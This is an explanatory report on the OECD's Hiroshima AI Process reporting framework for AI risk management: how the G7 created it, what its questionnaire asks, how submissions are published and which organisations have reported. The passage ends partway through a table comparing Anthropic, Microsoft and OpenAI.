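# The OECD Hiroshima reporting framework and its prospects as a common format for international AI reporting

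## What is the Hiroshima reporting framework and where did it come from?

The Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) reporting framework consists of a questionnaire on how organisations manage the risks of advanced artificial intelligence and rules for submitting and publishing the answers. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, has run it since February 2025. Participation is voluntary, and the OECD publishes each organisation's answers on its website as a HAIP report. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the framework as the first international one for voluntary public reporting on how organisations manage these risks.

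HAIP stands for Hiroshima AI Process, an initiative started in 2023 by the G7 (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, with the European Union taking part). Its main product for industry is the Hiroshima Code of Conduct, a list of 11 actions for organisations that develop advanced AI. The questionnaire came later, because the G7 had asked companies to follow the Code and needed a way to find out whether they did.

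### From a summit to a code

G7 leaders met in Hiroshima in May 2023, six months after the release of ChatGPT. The G7's *Hiroshima Leaders' Communiqué* (2023) covers AI in part of one paragraph, between education and cross-border data flows. The leaders told their ministers to set up a "Hiroshima AI process" by the end of the year to discuss generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images and other content. They suggested that the discussions cover governance, copyright, transparency, disinformation from abroad and responsible use. They also named the OECD as a partner, along with the Global Partnership on AI, a separate body that has since merged its work with the OECD's.

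The ministers moved quickly. On 7 September 2023 the G7 (2023) digital ministers endorsed an OECD report that took stock of the risks and opportunities of generative AI. On 30 October, in the G7's *Leaders' Statement on the Hiroshima AI Process* (2023), the leaders welcomed a set of guiding principles and the Code of Conduct, and called on developers to commit to the Code. The two documents share the same 11 headings, and the Code turns each into practical guidance. In plain words, the Code asks developers to:

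1. find, test for and reduce risks before release and throughout a system's life, with outside testers as well as their own;
2. look for vulnerabilities, incidents and misuse after release, and deal with them;
3. publish what their systems can and cannot do, and which uses suit them;
4. share information about risks and incidents with other developers, governments, civil society and academia;
5. adopt and disclose policies for governance, risk management and privacy;
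6. protect their systems against theft and intrusion, including by insiders;
7. help people recognise AI-generated content, for example through watermarks, where the technology allows;
8. give priority to research and investment that reduce risks to society, safety and security;
9. give priority to AI that addresses problems such as climate change, health and education;
10. help to develop international technical standards, and use them;
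11. manage the quality of training data, and protect personal data and intellectual property.

This list is broad. The first action alone in the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* covers help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive hacking, models that copy themselves, bias, and threats to democratic values. The ninth action is hardly about risk. The Code has no numerical test for which systems count as "advanced" and refers only to the most advanced ones, including foundation models (large models that serve as the base for many applications). Under the third action, the G7 asks for a transparency report on every significant new release, which is the closest the Code comes to a record of individual models.

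The G7 also presented the Code as something of a stopgap for organisations to follow "while governments develop more enduring and/or detailed governance and regulatory approaches". Each jurisdiction could implement the actions in its own way.

On 1 December 2023 the ministers combined the OECD report, the principles, the Code and some joint projects into what the G7's *Digital & Tech Ministers' Statement* (2023) calls the Comprehensive Policy Framework. They extended the principles from developers to everyone who supplies or uses advanced AI, and added a twelfth principle on digital literacy and responsible use. They also planned to seek support from governments outside the G7, many of which now support the process through a HAIP Friends Group.

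### From the code to a questionnaire

The Code already included a promise to develop "monitoring tools and mechanisms" in consultation with the OECD and others. The ministers repeated it in their December work plan, and Italy became responsible for acting on it when it took over the G7 presidency in 2024. Ministers met in Verona and Trento on 14 and 15 March. In the G7's *Ministerial Declaration* (2024), usually called the Trento Declaration, they undertook to find and introduce ways of monitoring how organisations that had voluntarily committed to the Code were applying it, with the OECD's support. Their stated aims were to foster accountability and to understand whether the Code was having any effect. G7 leaders confirmed in their Apulia communiqué that the mechanism would be a reporting framework.

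The OECD drafted the questionnaire with G7 governments and experts from business, universities, research institutes and civil society, then piloted it. The Italian presidency's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024), published on the UK government's website, lists 20 participating organisations from 10 countries: Canada, Denmark, Germany, Israel, Japan, the Netherlands, Spain, Switzerland, the UK and the US. Half of those countries are outside the G7, and two G7 members, France and Italy, are missing. The participants included developers of advanced AI, global technology companies, start-ups, academic bodies and firms that sell AI auditing. The pilot ended on 6 September 2024. The G7's *Ministerial Meeting on Technology and Digital* (2024) gives its start date as 19 July, but the overview gives 9 July.

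Participants liked the Code's coverage but had many complaints about the form. Digital Policy Alert's *Issued report on the pilot phase of the application of Hiroshima Process*, which summarizes the OECD's December 2024 findings, lists these complaints. They found that questions overlapped, instructions were unclear and key terms lacked explanations. They wanted the form to align with the other voluntary schemes they already reported to. They also worried about who would see their answers and what would happen to sensitive information.

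Even before the OECD published those findings, the Italian G7 presidency had planned to map existing AI reporting frameworks and trim the Hiroshima text accordingly, so that companies would not have to write the same thing several times. There was therefore some ambition from the start to make it a common format, although the plan mainly considered the forms used by other risk management schemes.

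The OECD launched version 1 of the framework on 7 February 2025, in connection with the AI Action Summit in Paris. Thirteen companies had pledged to complete it. They included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, along with many Japanese companies, including Fujitsu, NTT and SoftBank. The OECD said in its announcement that companies would for the first time be able to provide "comparable information" on how they manage AI risks. It set 15 April 2025 as the date for the first reports and accepted later ones on a rolling basis.

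Version 2.0 followed on 28 May 2026, after another pilot, at an event alongside the G7 digital ministers' meeting in Paris. In *Inside AI risk management* (Rendtorff-Smith, Choi and Russo, 2026), the OECD says it wanted to make reporting simpler, draw in more kinds of organisation, and catch up with AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. Version 1 had served mainly large model developers. The new version is also for companies that build on or use other people's models, and the OECD said it most hoped to help small and medium-sized enterprises. More than 50 companies had pledged to take part by launch day.

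### Why the OECD, and what "voluntary" means

The OECD is a forum in which governments compare policies, collect statistics and agree on common standards, most of which are not legally binding. It does not license or inspect companies. It has 38 member countries (*Framework, Standards, Applications and Best practices of Responsible AI*, 2025), including all seven in the G7.

The OECD was a natural choice for the G7, which has no permanent secretariat. The G7 presidency passes to another member every year (Japan in 2023, Italy in 2024, Canada in 2025, France in 2026), and an annual company questionnaire needs staff who stay from one year to the next. The OECD had also done much of the groundwork. The G7 wrote the Code to build on the OECD's 2019 AI principles, and the OECD produced the stocktaking report of September 2023.

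The Code is voluntary guidance, and an organisation that commits to it may still decide not to report. No law requires reporting, and there is no fine for not doing so. Organisations that take part accept some conditions, chiefly that they answer every question, renew the report each year and attest that it is accurate to the best of their knowledge. The OECD checks that a report is complete but not that its substance is true, and its heaviest sanction is to remove an organisation from the public list of participants. It also states that a place on the list is neither an endorsement nor a certificate of compliance with the Code. The ministers at Trento used the word "monitoring", which is a strong word for an arrangement that relies on each organisation's own account of itself.

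Charbel-Raphael Ségerie and Jonathan Salter write in *Bridging frameworks* (2026), an article on the OECD's AI policy site, that the framework differs from the European Union's AI legislation in being voluntary and public. Both features matter for any attempt to connect the framework with the information governments collect under their own laws.

### Frontier models, national filings and an international registry

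Governments have meanwhile begun making their own requests for information, which cover a narrower set of systems.

A *training run* is the computation that produces an AI model. Large numbers of specialised chips repeatedly adjust the model's internal values, often for weeks or months. Engineers measure a run's size by the total number of arithmetic operations the chips perform.

A *frontier model* is a general-purpose AI model among the most capable of its time. Because that definition shifts as the technology improves, laws usually set a threshold of computing power instead. California's Senate Bill 53, whose text Counsel Stack reproduces, applies to foundation models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. As the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* explains, that total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, which is further training that adapts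 an existing model. By contrast, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), a proposal for new international institutions, defines frontier AI as the models with the largest training runs yet, which may also threaten national security. The two approaches covered much the same systems in 2025, but may not for long, because training runs are growing and the legal threshold is fixed.

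A *national filing* is information about a frontier model or its developer that the developer gives to an authority or publishes under a law or government programme. The term also covers filings under EU and US state law. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) describes examples from California and New York. Each state passed a law in 2025 requiring large developers to publish a plan for managing severe risks and to report safety incidents to the state. Developers must report within 24 hours in California if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and within 72 hours in New York for safety incidents.

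An *international registry* would be a record, shared by several governments, of frontier models or of the training runs that produce them. The proposal extends an idea that its supporters first developed for single countries. *AI Model Registries* (2024) argues for national registries on the grounds that governments know little about what developers are building and depend largely on what developers volunteer, so they cannot foresee safety problems or write well-informed policy. A registry would give them basic facts about developers, their models and what those models can do. The argument for an international registry is that a government can only require developers within its reach to file, so its own registry gives it no information about training runs elsewhere. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* therefore looks for ways to harmonise national regimes, so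 that governments can be confident nobody is secretly carrying out a dangerous frontier training run.

Governments that report to a shared registry would need a common format. If one country counted only the computing power of the original training run and another added fine-tuning, as California does, the same model would enter the registry with two different sizes, and might count as a frontier model in one country but not in the other. Countries could also differ over what counts as an incident, when a model counts as new, or which company is its developer. Governments could negotiate a format from scratch, or they could start from the Hiroshima framework, an international template already in use. G7 governments commissioned it, and several leading frontier developers have helped to test it or pledged to complete it.

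The G7 and the OECD built the framework to publicise company practice, not to register models. According to the OECD's *G7 reporting framework*, the aims are to make measures against risk more transparent and easier to compare, and to spread good practice. Each report covers an organisation and is meant for the general public, and since May 2026 the OECD has been inviting a much wider range of companies to take part. A model registry would cover only the very few companies that can afford a frontier training run, and some of its entries would probably be visible only to governments. It is an open question whether one template could serve both purposes, and how much governments would have to change or add to make that possible.

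## What does the questionnaire ask, and what happens to the answers?

Both versions of the questionnaire have the same seven sections, which together cover all 11 actions in the Hiroshima Code of Conduct. The OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct* lists the 39 questions in version 1, nearly all of which have an empty text box for the answer. The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0* has 31 numbered questions, most of which begin with boxes to tick. In both versions, an organisation mainly describes its practices, such as how it tests its systems and who approves a release.

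### The seven sections

The questionnaire opens with risk identification and evaluation. One question in version 1 begins "Describe how your organization conducts testing (e.g., red-teaming)". Red-teaming means deliberately attacking or provoking a system to find its weaknesses, and the OECD wants to know how an organisation uses such tests to decide whether a model is ready to leave development. A full answer would take a few paragraphs, while the next question, on whether the organisation uses incident reports to identify risks, needs only a yes or no. In version 2.0, the organisation ticks its methods on a list of 17, then describes how it decides to deploy a system, including who has the authority and what evidence they need. It also states whether any government AI safety or security institute takes part.

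The next questions cover risk management and information security. Version 1 includes questions such as "When does testing take place in secure environments, if at all, and how?" and "Does your organization have an insider threat detection program?" The OECD also asks how organisations limit access to unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run. In version 2.0, most of these questions are checklists of measures such as isolated networks, staff vetting and secure storage, with a request to describe the main ones. Because the OECD publishes the answers, a sensible company will leave out the details of its defences.

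The same section covers copyright. Most of the boxes in version 2.0 describe safeguards, such as respecting machine-readable requests not to train on a website's content. Two look more like a developer's legal defence. One covers training that is "a non-consumptive use of any underlying data", and the other covers cleaning data as part of a "transformative" process. The word "transformative" has a particular meaning in US copyright law.

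The third section, on transparency reporting, comes closest to covering individual models, because it concerns the documents developers publish about them. In version 1, the OECD asks how often organisations update these documents and "How are new significant releases reflected in such reports?" Organisations describe what they do and can link to the documents. Version 2.0 has a yes/no question on whether such documentation exists, a list of possible contents to tick, and a request for links. It also has a new question on whether the organisation publishes statistics on how people use its AI. The OECD took this question from the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, another voluntary scheme.

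The fourth section deals with governance and incidents. One of the easier questions in version 1 is "Are relevant staff trained on your organization's governance policies and risk management practices?", which calls for a yes and a description of the training. In version 2.0 the organisation also ticks which bodies oversee AI risk, from the board of directors to an independent advisory body, and explains who is ultimately accountable. On incidents, an organisation explains whether it records how it dealt with those reported and whether it shares information about them. Neither version has a question on what the incidents were or how many there were.

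The fifth section, on content authentication, has only two main questions. Organisations explain how they allow users "to know when they are interacting with an advanced AI system" and say whether they label or watermark AI-generated content. They are expected to describe notices, labels and technical standards. Version 2.0 adds a box about telling users when a system is acting on their behalf, for example by making a purchase or sending a message.

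In the last two sections, on research and public benefit, the OECD mostly asks for examples. Version 1 of the sixth section has a question about research or investment "to minimize socio-economic and/or environmental risks from AI", which an organisation can answer by naming projects without saying what it spends on them. Among the research topics, version 2.0 lists "data quality and representativeness" and "information integrity" in place of bias, disinformation and fairness. In the seventh section, two of the four questions in version 1 refer to the UN Sustainable Development Goals. Version 2.0 drops these references and has only two questions, one on digital literacy and one on projects with "societal or public benefits".

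### What version 2.0 changed

Organisations from seven countries took part in the pilot of version 2.0, according to OECD (2026), and individual experts also advised on the form. The question on how organisations classify risk is one example of how the form changed.

| | Version 1, question 1a | Version 2.0, questions 1 and 1A |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | How the organisation defines or classifies AI risks, "such as unreasonable risks" | Question 1: how it defines or classifies AI risks. Question 1A: how it sets the thresholds at which severe risks become "unreasonable" |
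| Form of answer | One text box | Five tick-boxes for question 1, a text box for 1A |
| Suggested answers | None | An internal classification; extra safeguards once a model reaches a set level of dangerous capability; outside frameworks, which the organisation names; consultation with outsiders; other |
| If the organisation has no formal thresholds | No guidance | It may describe its policies, decision criteria or governance processes |

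Under version 1, companies could answer the same question in very different ways. OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) begins its answer to question 1a with the company's Preparedness Framework, under which OpenAI tracks several categories of risk and rates its models in a scorecard. Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) answers in one sentence that directs readers to a section of the Transparency Hub on the company's website.

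According to OECD staff, the new format's tick-boxes show how many organisations report a practice, and the free text shows how they carry it out. However, a list of practices also shows respondents what a good answer looks like, and ticking a box takes less effort than describing a practice that may not exist.

The new version, which OECD (2026) calls "streamlined", has eight fewer numbered questions than version 1 but more than 40 lettered follow-ups, up from eight. Some of these follow-ups apply only after a particular answer. A large developer probably has more fields to fill in than before, though many need only a tick. During the pilot, the OECD's *How to complete the HAIP Reporting Framework* estimated that the questionnaire would take three to four hours, depending on how easily an organisation could gather the information.

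An organisation now starts by ticking whether it is a model developer, an application developer (a company that builds products on top of AI models), a deployer (one that puts AI systems to use), or several of these. Symbols beside each question show which roles the OECD recommends it for. By these symbols, 30 of the 31 questions are for model developers, 30 are for application developers and 22 are for deployers. Only one question, on the sources of training data, is for model developers alone. A company that trains frontier models therefore gets nearly the same questionnaire as one that builds a chatbot on somebody else's model.

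AI agents hardly featured in version 1, and the word "agent" does not appear in its questions. Version 2.0 has a yes/no question on whether an organisation develops or deploys them. Organisations that answer yes then tick the controls they apply, such as limits on which tools an agent may use, human approval for sensitive actions, and logs of what the agent did. Other questions have boxes for emergency controls that interrupt an agent and for risks that arise when several agents interact. The OECD's *Governing agentic AI* reports that 26 of the first 31 organisations to use the new version develop or deploy agents.

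The OECD also gave more emphasis to thresholds, the points at which a risk becomes serious enough to require action. Question 1A refers to the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a set of voluntary promises by AI developers, as one source of thresholds based on what a model can do. It also invites organisations to describe how their safeguards increase with a model's capability. The OECD sets no threshold of its own and leaves each organisation to explain the thresholds it uses.

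Systemic risk, roughly the risk of harm that spreads widely through society or the economy, gets little attention in the questionnaire. "Indicative thresholds associated with systemic risks" appear only in a tick-box on the contents of an organisation's public documents. The same box covers capabilities, limitations and suitable uses, so a company could tick it without publishing any threshold. Elsewhere, the OECD replaced version 1's mention of "systemic risks" with a reference to broad and possibly cascading socio-economic effects.

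Finally, nearly every question now has a field called "Tools used / Metrics used". It links the form to the OECD.AI Catalogue of Tools and Metrics for Trustworthy AI, an online collection of tools and measures for checking and managing AI systems. Organisations can cite an entry from the catalogue or propose a new one. If they use the catalogue's names consistently, readers should be able to search for every organisation that uses a particular testing tool, which is hard with free text.

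### Organisations, not models

Nearly all the questions are about "your organization", and there is no separate form for each product or model. Under version 1, though, respondents could decide how much of the organisation to cover. Of the 24 reports that Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026) examined in *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, 13 took a company-wide approach, ten combined company policies with material on specific models, and one concentrated more on models. Companies had told the OECD that they were unsure whether to write about their general practices or about particular systems.

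Version 2.0 makes an organisation's role clearer, but a company that both trains models and sells applications can tick both roles, and it then gives one set of answers for everything it does.

Neither version of the questionnaire asks for a model's name, the computing power used to train it, or the dates or location of its training run. Version 2.0 has a box for giving users access to information such as the model version, but an organisation that ticks it does not have to say which version. Another box covers research on energy use and computational efficiency, but does not ask for figures. The question on training data is about how the organisation informs people about its sources.

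Companies can choose to mention specific models in their reports. Anthropic's 2025 report names Claude 3.7 Sonnet because some of its answers link to that model's system card (a document on a model's abilities and risks). Readers have to follow such links to learn about a particular model, and the linked pages may change. Anthropic stated in the same report that it updates its Transparency Hub with each model release, so a report from April 2025 may now lead to information about later models.

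The OECD's public list of reports adds only each organisation's name, country, reporting period (a quarter of the year) and publication date. A company that released five frontier models in a year could give much the same answers as one that released none. For a national government that wants to know about training runs, this is a more basic problem than the vagueness of some questions.

### From submission to publication

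The OECD set out the full submission rules for version 1 and repeated most of them in its *Frequently Asked Questions* for the version 2.0 pilot. The shorter disclaimer on its current reports page confirms the rules on publication, confidential information and endorsement, but omits several others, including the grounds for removing an organisation. The omitted rules may well still apply.

Eligibility depends on where an organisation is based. Under the version 1 rules, its home jurisdiction must meet at least one of three conditions:

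- it is a member of the OECD;
- it is a member of the Global Partnership on AI;
- it adheres to the OECD Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence, the formal text that contains the OECD's AI principles.

A developer based outside the eligible countries cannot report, however large its models are. The pilot rules kept a country test, and the OECD promised to check that organisations met it. The OECD's current overview page, *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, describes eligible organisations by what they do (developing, deploying or providing AI) and does not mention a country test. The OECD would probably have announced dropping the condition, but a company from an ineligible country has reason to ask whether it still applies.

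An eligible organisation completes the form online and can save a draft. Staff can circulate a Word copy to prepare their answers, but the OECD accepts only the online version. Version 1 ends with a box for confirming that the information is "accurate and truthful" to the best of the organisation's knowledge. The Word copy of version 2.0 has no such box, although the pilot rules still required the attestation. The current OECD disclaimer makes organisations solely responsible for accuracy. By submitting, they also confirm that they have the necessary internal authorisations and accept responsibility for anything they disclose, even by accident.

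The OECD does little checking of its own. Under the version 1 rules, its staff confirm that the organisation is in an eligible jurisdiction, that it has answered every question and that links and other supporting materials are accessible. *OECD launches voluntary reporting framework on AI risk management practices* (2025), a summary by the law firm Covington on Inside Global Tech, described the same checks at the launch. The completeness requirement is also easy to meet. Bogen and colleagues note that several organisations answered "not applicable" to a number of questions in version 1, and in version 2.0 the OECD provides a box for that answer on many questions. In its current disclaimer, the OECD says it "does not review, screen, verify, or redact" content before publication. That could still allow a simple check for blank fields, which a web form can do automatically, but it is less clear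 whether anyone still tests the links.

The OECD then publishes the report in full under the submitting organisation's name. It will not redact anything, so organisations have to leave out whatever they want to keep private. An earlier version of the OECD disclaimer said that organisations "should not" include confidential or proprietary data. The current version says they "must not", and also covers personal and "otherwise sensitive" information. This rule is sensible for a public website, but it means developers cannot use the form to share information they would give a government only in confidence.

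The one possible exception is that the version 1 and pilot rules allow the OECD to request "additional non-public supporting information". The OECD may also ask for complementary submissions between annual reports. The rules do not specify what a request could cover, who would see the reply or how the OECD would protect it. Companies could reasonably want to know all of this before sending anything sensitive.

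The OECD does not always publish reports quickly. The current list gives 2 October 2026 as the publication date for all 31 reports that organisations submitted between June and September. For 19 first-round reports, the list gives publication dates between February and April 2025, but Bogen and colleagues write that the OECD published the first 19 at the beginning of May. The earlier dates may be submission dates. Delays and uncertain dates matter little for an annual account of company practice, but they would matter more in a registry whose users needed to know when a government or the public first had the information.

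The OECD also uses the reports for its own research. It analysed the first round in 2025 and plans another analytical report on the second. It originally asked for submissions for that report by 1 September 2026, but its staff now give a cut-off of 15 January 2027. Organisations can still report at any time.

### Listing, renewal and removal

An organisation that commits to the Code and completes the questionnaire can appear under the OECD's HAIP Brand, a public display of participants' names, logos and reports. Listing is not an endorsement or a certificate, and according to the OECD's current disclaimer, taking part does not amount to compliance with, or equivalence to, other frameworks. A developer therefore cannot assume that its HAIP report will satisfy a national law, even where the questions overlap. A government would have to decide for itself whether to accept a HAIP report in place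 of a national filing.

The rules on renewal are inconsistent. Under the version 1 and pilot rules, an organisation must complete the questionnaire at least every 12 months. In its announcements of version 2.0, the OECD "invited" organisations to update their reports annually, which sounds optional. Inside Global Tech also wrote of an invitation in February 2025, so the softer wording is not new.

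In practice, the OECD seems to tolerate late renewals. At the end of November 2026, the latest reports it listed from SoftBank and the Israeli company AI21 dated from spring 2025, and Amazon's was from October 2025. SoftBank and Amazon were among the companies that had pledged in May to report under version 2.0. The OECD may be keeping old reports as an archive, which would help anyone tracking changes over time, but the list does not mark which reports have expired.

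Under the version 1 and pilot rules, the OECD may remove an organisation from the brand page on four grounds. The first three are failing to renew, being based in an ineligible jurisdiction, and not responding in time to a request for a complementary submission. The fourth is acting in a way that was "not in line with its submission", or giving information that was not accurate and true to the best of the organisation's knowledge.

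Only this last ground concerns the truth of a report. Since the OECD does not check the substance, it would probably have to learn of a false answer from someone else, such as a journalist, a regulator or a former employee. The rules include no procedure for complaints and do not specify who would investigate one or whether the organisation could appeal. Even a proven falsehood would not lead to automatic removal, because under the rules the OECD "may" delist but does not have to.

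## Who has reported, and what did they say?

By 30 November 2026, the OECD had listed 60 HAIP reports from 44 organisations. Twenty-five date from 2025 and used version 1 of the questionnaire. Another 31 arrived between June and September 2026, under version 2.0, and four followed in November. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI reported in both years, while Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers have never reported.

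### The two rounds

The first batch, in spring 2025, had 19 reports. TELUS Digital, part of the Canadian telecoms group TELUS, brought the total to 20 at the end of May. Five more organisations reported between October and December: Amazon, the Japanese companies Hitachi and ABEJA, the Danish video software company Milestone, and Infosys, an IT services company that describes itself as the first Indian participant.

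These dates resolve a discrepancy over how many reports the OECD's main study of the first round covered. The abstract of *How are AI developers managing risks* (Perset and Fialho Esposito, 2025), published in the OECD's series of AI papers, gives the number as 20. OECD staff wrote in November 2026 that the study covered 25, and the OECD's page about the framework gives the same figure. The correct number must be 20, because the study came out on 25 September 2025, before the last five organisations had reported. *広島AIプロセス「報告枠組み」参加に向けた手引き* (2026), a guide by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications for organisations thinking of taking part, also counts 20 participants by June 2025 and 25 by May 2026.

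Sixteen of the 25 organisations that reported in 2025 did so again in the main 2026 round, alongside 15 newcomers. The other nine had not renewed by the end of November, when their reports were all more than a year old. They are ABEJA, AI21, Amazon, KYP.ai, Milestone, Preferred Networks, SoftBank, TELUS Digital and West Lake, a small American research and education business. TELUS did renew, and its report may cover its subsidiary TELUS Digital. Even if it does, about a third of the 2025 participants had not taken up the OECD's invitation to update their reports every year.

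### Countries, sizes and roles

| Country | 2025 | June to September 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| Japan | 9 | 7 | 1 |
| United States | 7 | 6 | 1 |
| Canada | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Germany | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| South Korea | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| India | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Romania | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Luxembourg | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Denmark | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Israel | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **25** | **31** | **4** |

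Organisations in G7 countries produced 20 of the 25 reports in 2025 and 27 of the 31 in the main 2026 round. None has come from Italy, whose G7 presidency oversaw the drafting of the questionnaire, or from the UK. (Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but its parent company reports from the United States.)

France changed the most, going from no reports in 2025 to nine in the main 2026 round. It held the G7 presidency in 2026, and Tech7, an alliance of technology industry groups from the G7 countries, organised the launch of version 2.0 in Paris. Japan started the Hiroshima process and had the most reports in 2025. Its ministry's guide explains version 1 question by question for readers from senior managers to legal and security staff, and includes common practices from the published reports. Canada, which held the G7 presidency in 2025, produced a toolkit that refers small businesses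 to the framework. The number of Canadian reports rose from two to four.

Turnout therefore seems to depend a good deal on whether a government is promoting the scheme at home. Italy is an exception, although its presidency ended before the framework opened. The numbers are small, and French companies may have been waiting for a simpler form, but participation may not keep growing once the French presidency ends.

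Most of the first organisations to report were large. Bogen and colleagues sorted 24 of the reports from 2025 by the OECD's size classes and found 18 large organisations, three medium-sized ones and three micro-enterprises, which have fewer than ten employees. The micro-enterprises were West Lake, the Romanian company MGOIT and a German consultancy called Data Privacy and AI. Fayston Preparatory School in South Korea was one of the medium-sized organisations. An organisation's size had little to do with the length of its report. MGOIT's report was 22 pages long, more than twice the length of Anthropic's, and all nine Japanese reports were between 10 and 18 pages.

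The OECD's public list does not show which role each organisation selected. At least five of the 31 organisations in the main 2026 round train large general-purpose models: Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Several Japanese groups, such as NTT and NEC, also train language models, though mostly smaller ones. Many of the newcomers mainly apply AI to a particular business. They include the Paris metro operator RATP, the freelance marketplace Malt, the legal research company Jus Mundi and the Japanese health technology company Ubie.

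This variety helps anyone who wants to know how a transport operator or a legal research company handles AI, but few of these organisations would have any models to list in a registry of frontier models.

### Which frontier developers took part

| Developer | 2025 report | 2026 report, as of 30 November |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes |
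| Amazon | Yes, in October | Pledged, none listed |
| Cohere | No | Yes |
| Mistral AI | No | Pledged, none listed |
| Meta | No | No |
| xAI | No | No |
| Chinese developers | No | No |

When the OECD (2026) launched version 2.0, its published list of pledges included Amazon and Mistral AI, the leading French model developer. In the first round, Amazon pledged in February 2025 but did not report until the end of October, six months after the other large American companies. The OECD has never published a report from Mistral. Either company may have sent in a report that the OECD has yet to publish, since it held back the entire summer round until October.

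Many other organisations have yet to act on their pledges. According to Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, 57 organisations had pledged to use version 2.0 by the launch. Six months later, only about 20 of them had a 2026 report on the OECD's list. Capgemini, Sopra Steria, Zalando and SoftBank were among the larger companies without one, along with many French start-ups. They can still meet the OECD's extended January deadline for its next study, so it is too early to say they have broken their pledges. Anthropic, NTT and Hitachi reported without appearing on the list of pledges.

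Meta and xAI, both American companies, could have reported under any version of the rules, but neither was on the list of pledges for 2026.

China meets none of the conditions in the OECD's country test. If that test still applies, Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba cannot report from China, so their absence does not show whether they would be willing to.

For an international registry, these gaps matter more than the total of 60 reports. Four of the most important frontier developers have already completed the template twice, and their familiarity with it is an advantage. But a registry that relied on the same volunteers would have no entries from Meta, xAI or any company in China, the developers that other governments may most need information about.

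### What the first reports contained

The OECD's study describes what the first 20 organisations wrote about their own practices. The OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting* condenses the study into ten findings, mostly using words such as "many" and "most" instead of numbers. The OECD (2025) announced the study by claiming that leading developers "are taking significant steps" to make their systems more robust and secure. The evidence doesn't fully support this claim, because the reports can show which steps companies say they take, but not how well those steps work.

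Many organisations reported identifying risks by red-teaming their systems and using AI tools to help evaluate them. They combined measurements with expert judgement, and often drew on the OECD's AI principles or the EU's AI Act to classify risks. Developers of highly capable models had also adopted capability thresholds that trigger extra safeguards. Larger technology companies paid more attention to risks to society as a whole and had more advanced ways of evaluating their systems, while smaller organisations tended to look at particular applications.

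Microsoft's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) shows what "AI tools" can mean in practice. Microsoft runs automated tests that usually involve three AI systems:

1. The first is the model or product under test.
2. A second model plays a hostile user and holds conversations with the first.
3. A third model grades each conversation, following instructions from human experts.

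Microsoft compares the grades with those of human reviewers and adjusts the instructions where they disagree. It then uses the grades to calculate how often a system produces a given kind of harmful content. In 2024 it extended these tests to election information and to the copying of protected material such as song lyrics, news and code. Another company could learn from this account of the method, but Microsoft does not include the resulting scores in its answer, so a reader cannot tell from it whether any particular model did well.

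The OECD found that organisations used several layers of protection to manage risks and security. They tested systems in secure environments, released them in stages, filtered training data, adjusted models through further training and screened outputs. Many also used ordinary cybersecurity measures, such as hiring people to attempt break-ins and checking every request for access, even from inside the network. A few were looking into security problems related to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match people at most kinds of intellectual work.

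Companies that sell to consumers published documents about their models, while those that sell to other businesses mostly gave the information in contracts, which outsiders cannot see. Organisations commonly worked with academics and governments, but less often with civil society.

For handling incidents, organisations described response plans, specialised committees and board oversight. The OECD also saw a greater willingness to share lessons from failures. Microsoft gives one of the clearer descriptions of incident response. Expert teams sort incoming reports and, if one is serious enough, specialists assemble a team to find the cause and fix it. Afterwards, the company typically reviews what happened and makes changes. Employees can also raise concerns anonymously. Anthropic cites an agreement among members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of leading developers, to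 share information about threats and vulnerabilities.

Organisations had made less progress on labelling AI-generated content. Most told users about AI through their policies or the design of their products. Larger companies were piloting technical methods, including watermarks and content credentials, which are signed records attached to a file that show where it came from. The OECD concluded that adoption of these methods "remains limited".

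The OECD's finding of "piloting" is probably a fair description of the 20 organisations together, but some of the largest companies had moved beyond trials. Microsoft reported in April 2025 that every image from its Bing Image Creator carried content credentials, and that LinkedIn automatically labelled content that had them. OpenAI also reported that it had adopted the same technical standard, known as C2PA after the industry coalition behind it.

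Organisations gave many examples for the last two themes, research and public benefit. They described safety research on cybersecurity, bias and fairness, often with universities or governments, and projects in health care, education, accessibility and climate. The OECD concluded that investment in AI safety was growing, but its ten findings include no amounts, and a single round of reports seems unlikely to establish a trend on its own.

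Several participants told the OECD that completing the form had unexpectedly improved communication between their technical, legal and executive teams. Some took part to signal support for international norms, others to prepare for regulation or reassure clients. Participants objected strongly to any ranking of the reports because they thought it could penalize honesty and deter others from taking part.

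That objection is reasonable for a voluntary scheme, where a company gains nothing by admitting a weakness. It would be awkward for a government registry, though, because governments would want to compare developers and pay more attention to some than to others. The OECD acknowledged that the variety of participants sometimes made the reports hard to compare, and outside reviewers raised the same problem.

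### How three developers answered the same question

The 2025 reports from Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI show that even companies doing similar work could give very different answers, for example to the first question in version 1, on how an organisation classifies AI risks. Bogen and colleagues counted 10 pages for Anthropic, 30 for OpenAI and 60 for Microsoft, whose report was the longest of the 24 they examined.

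| | Anthropic | Microsoft | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
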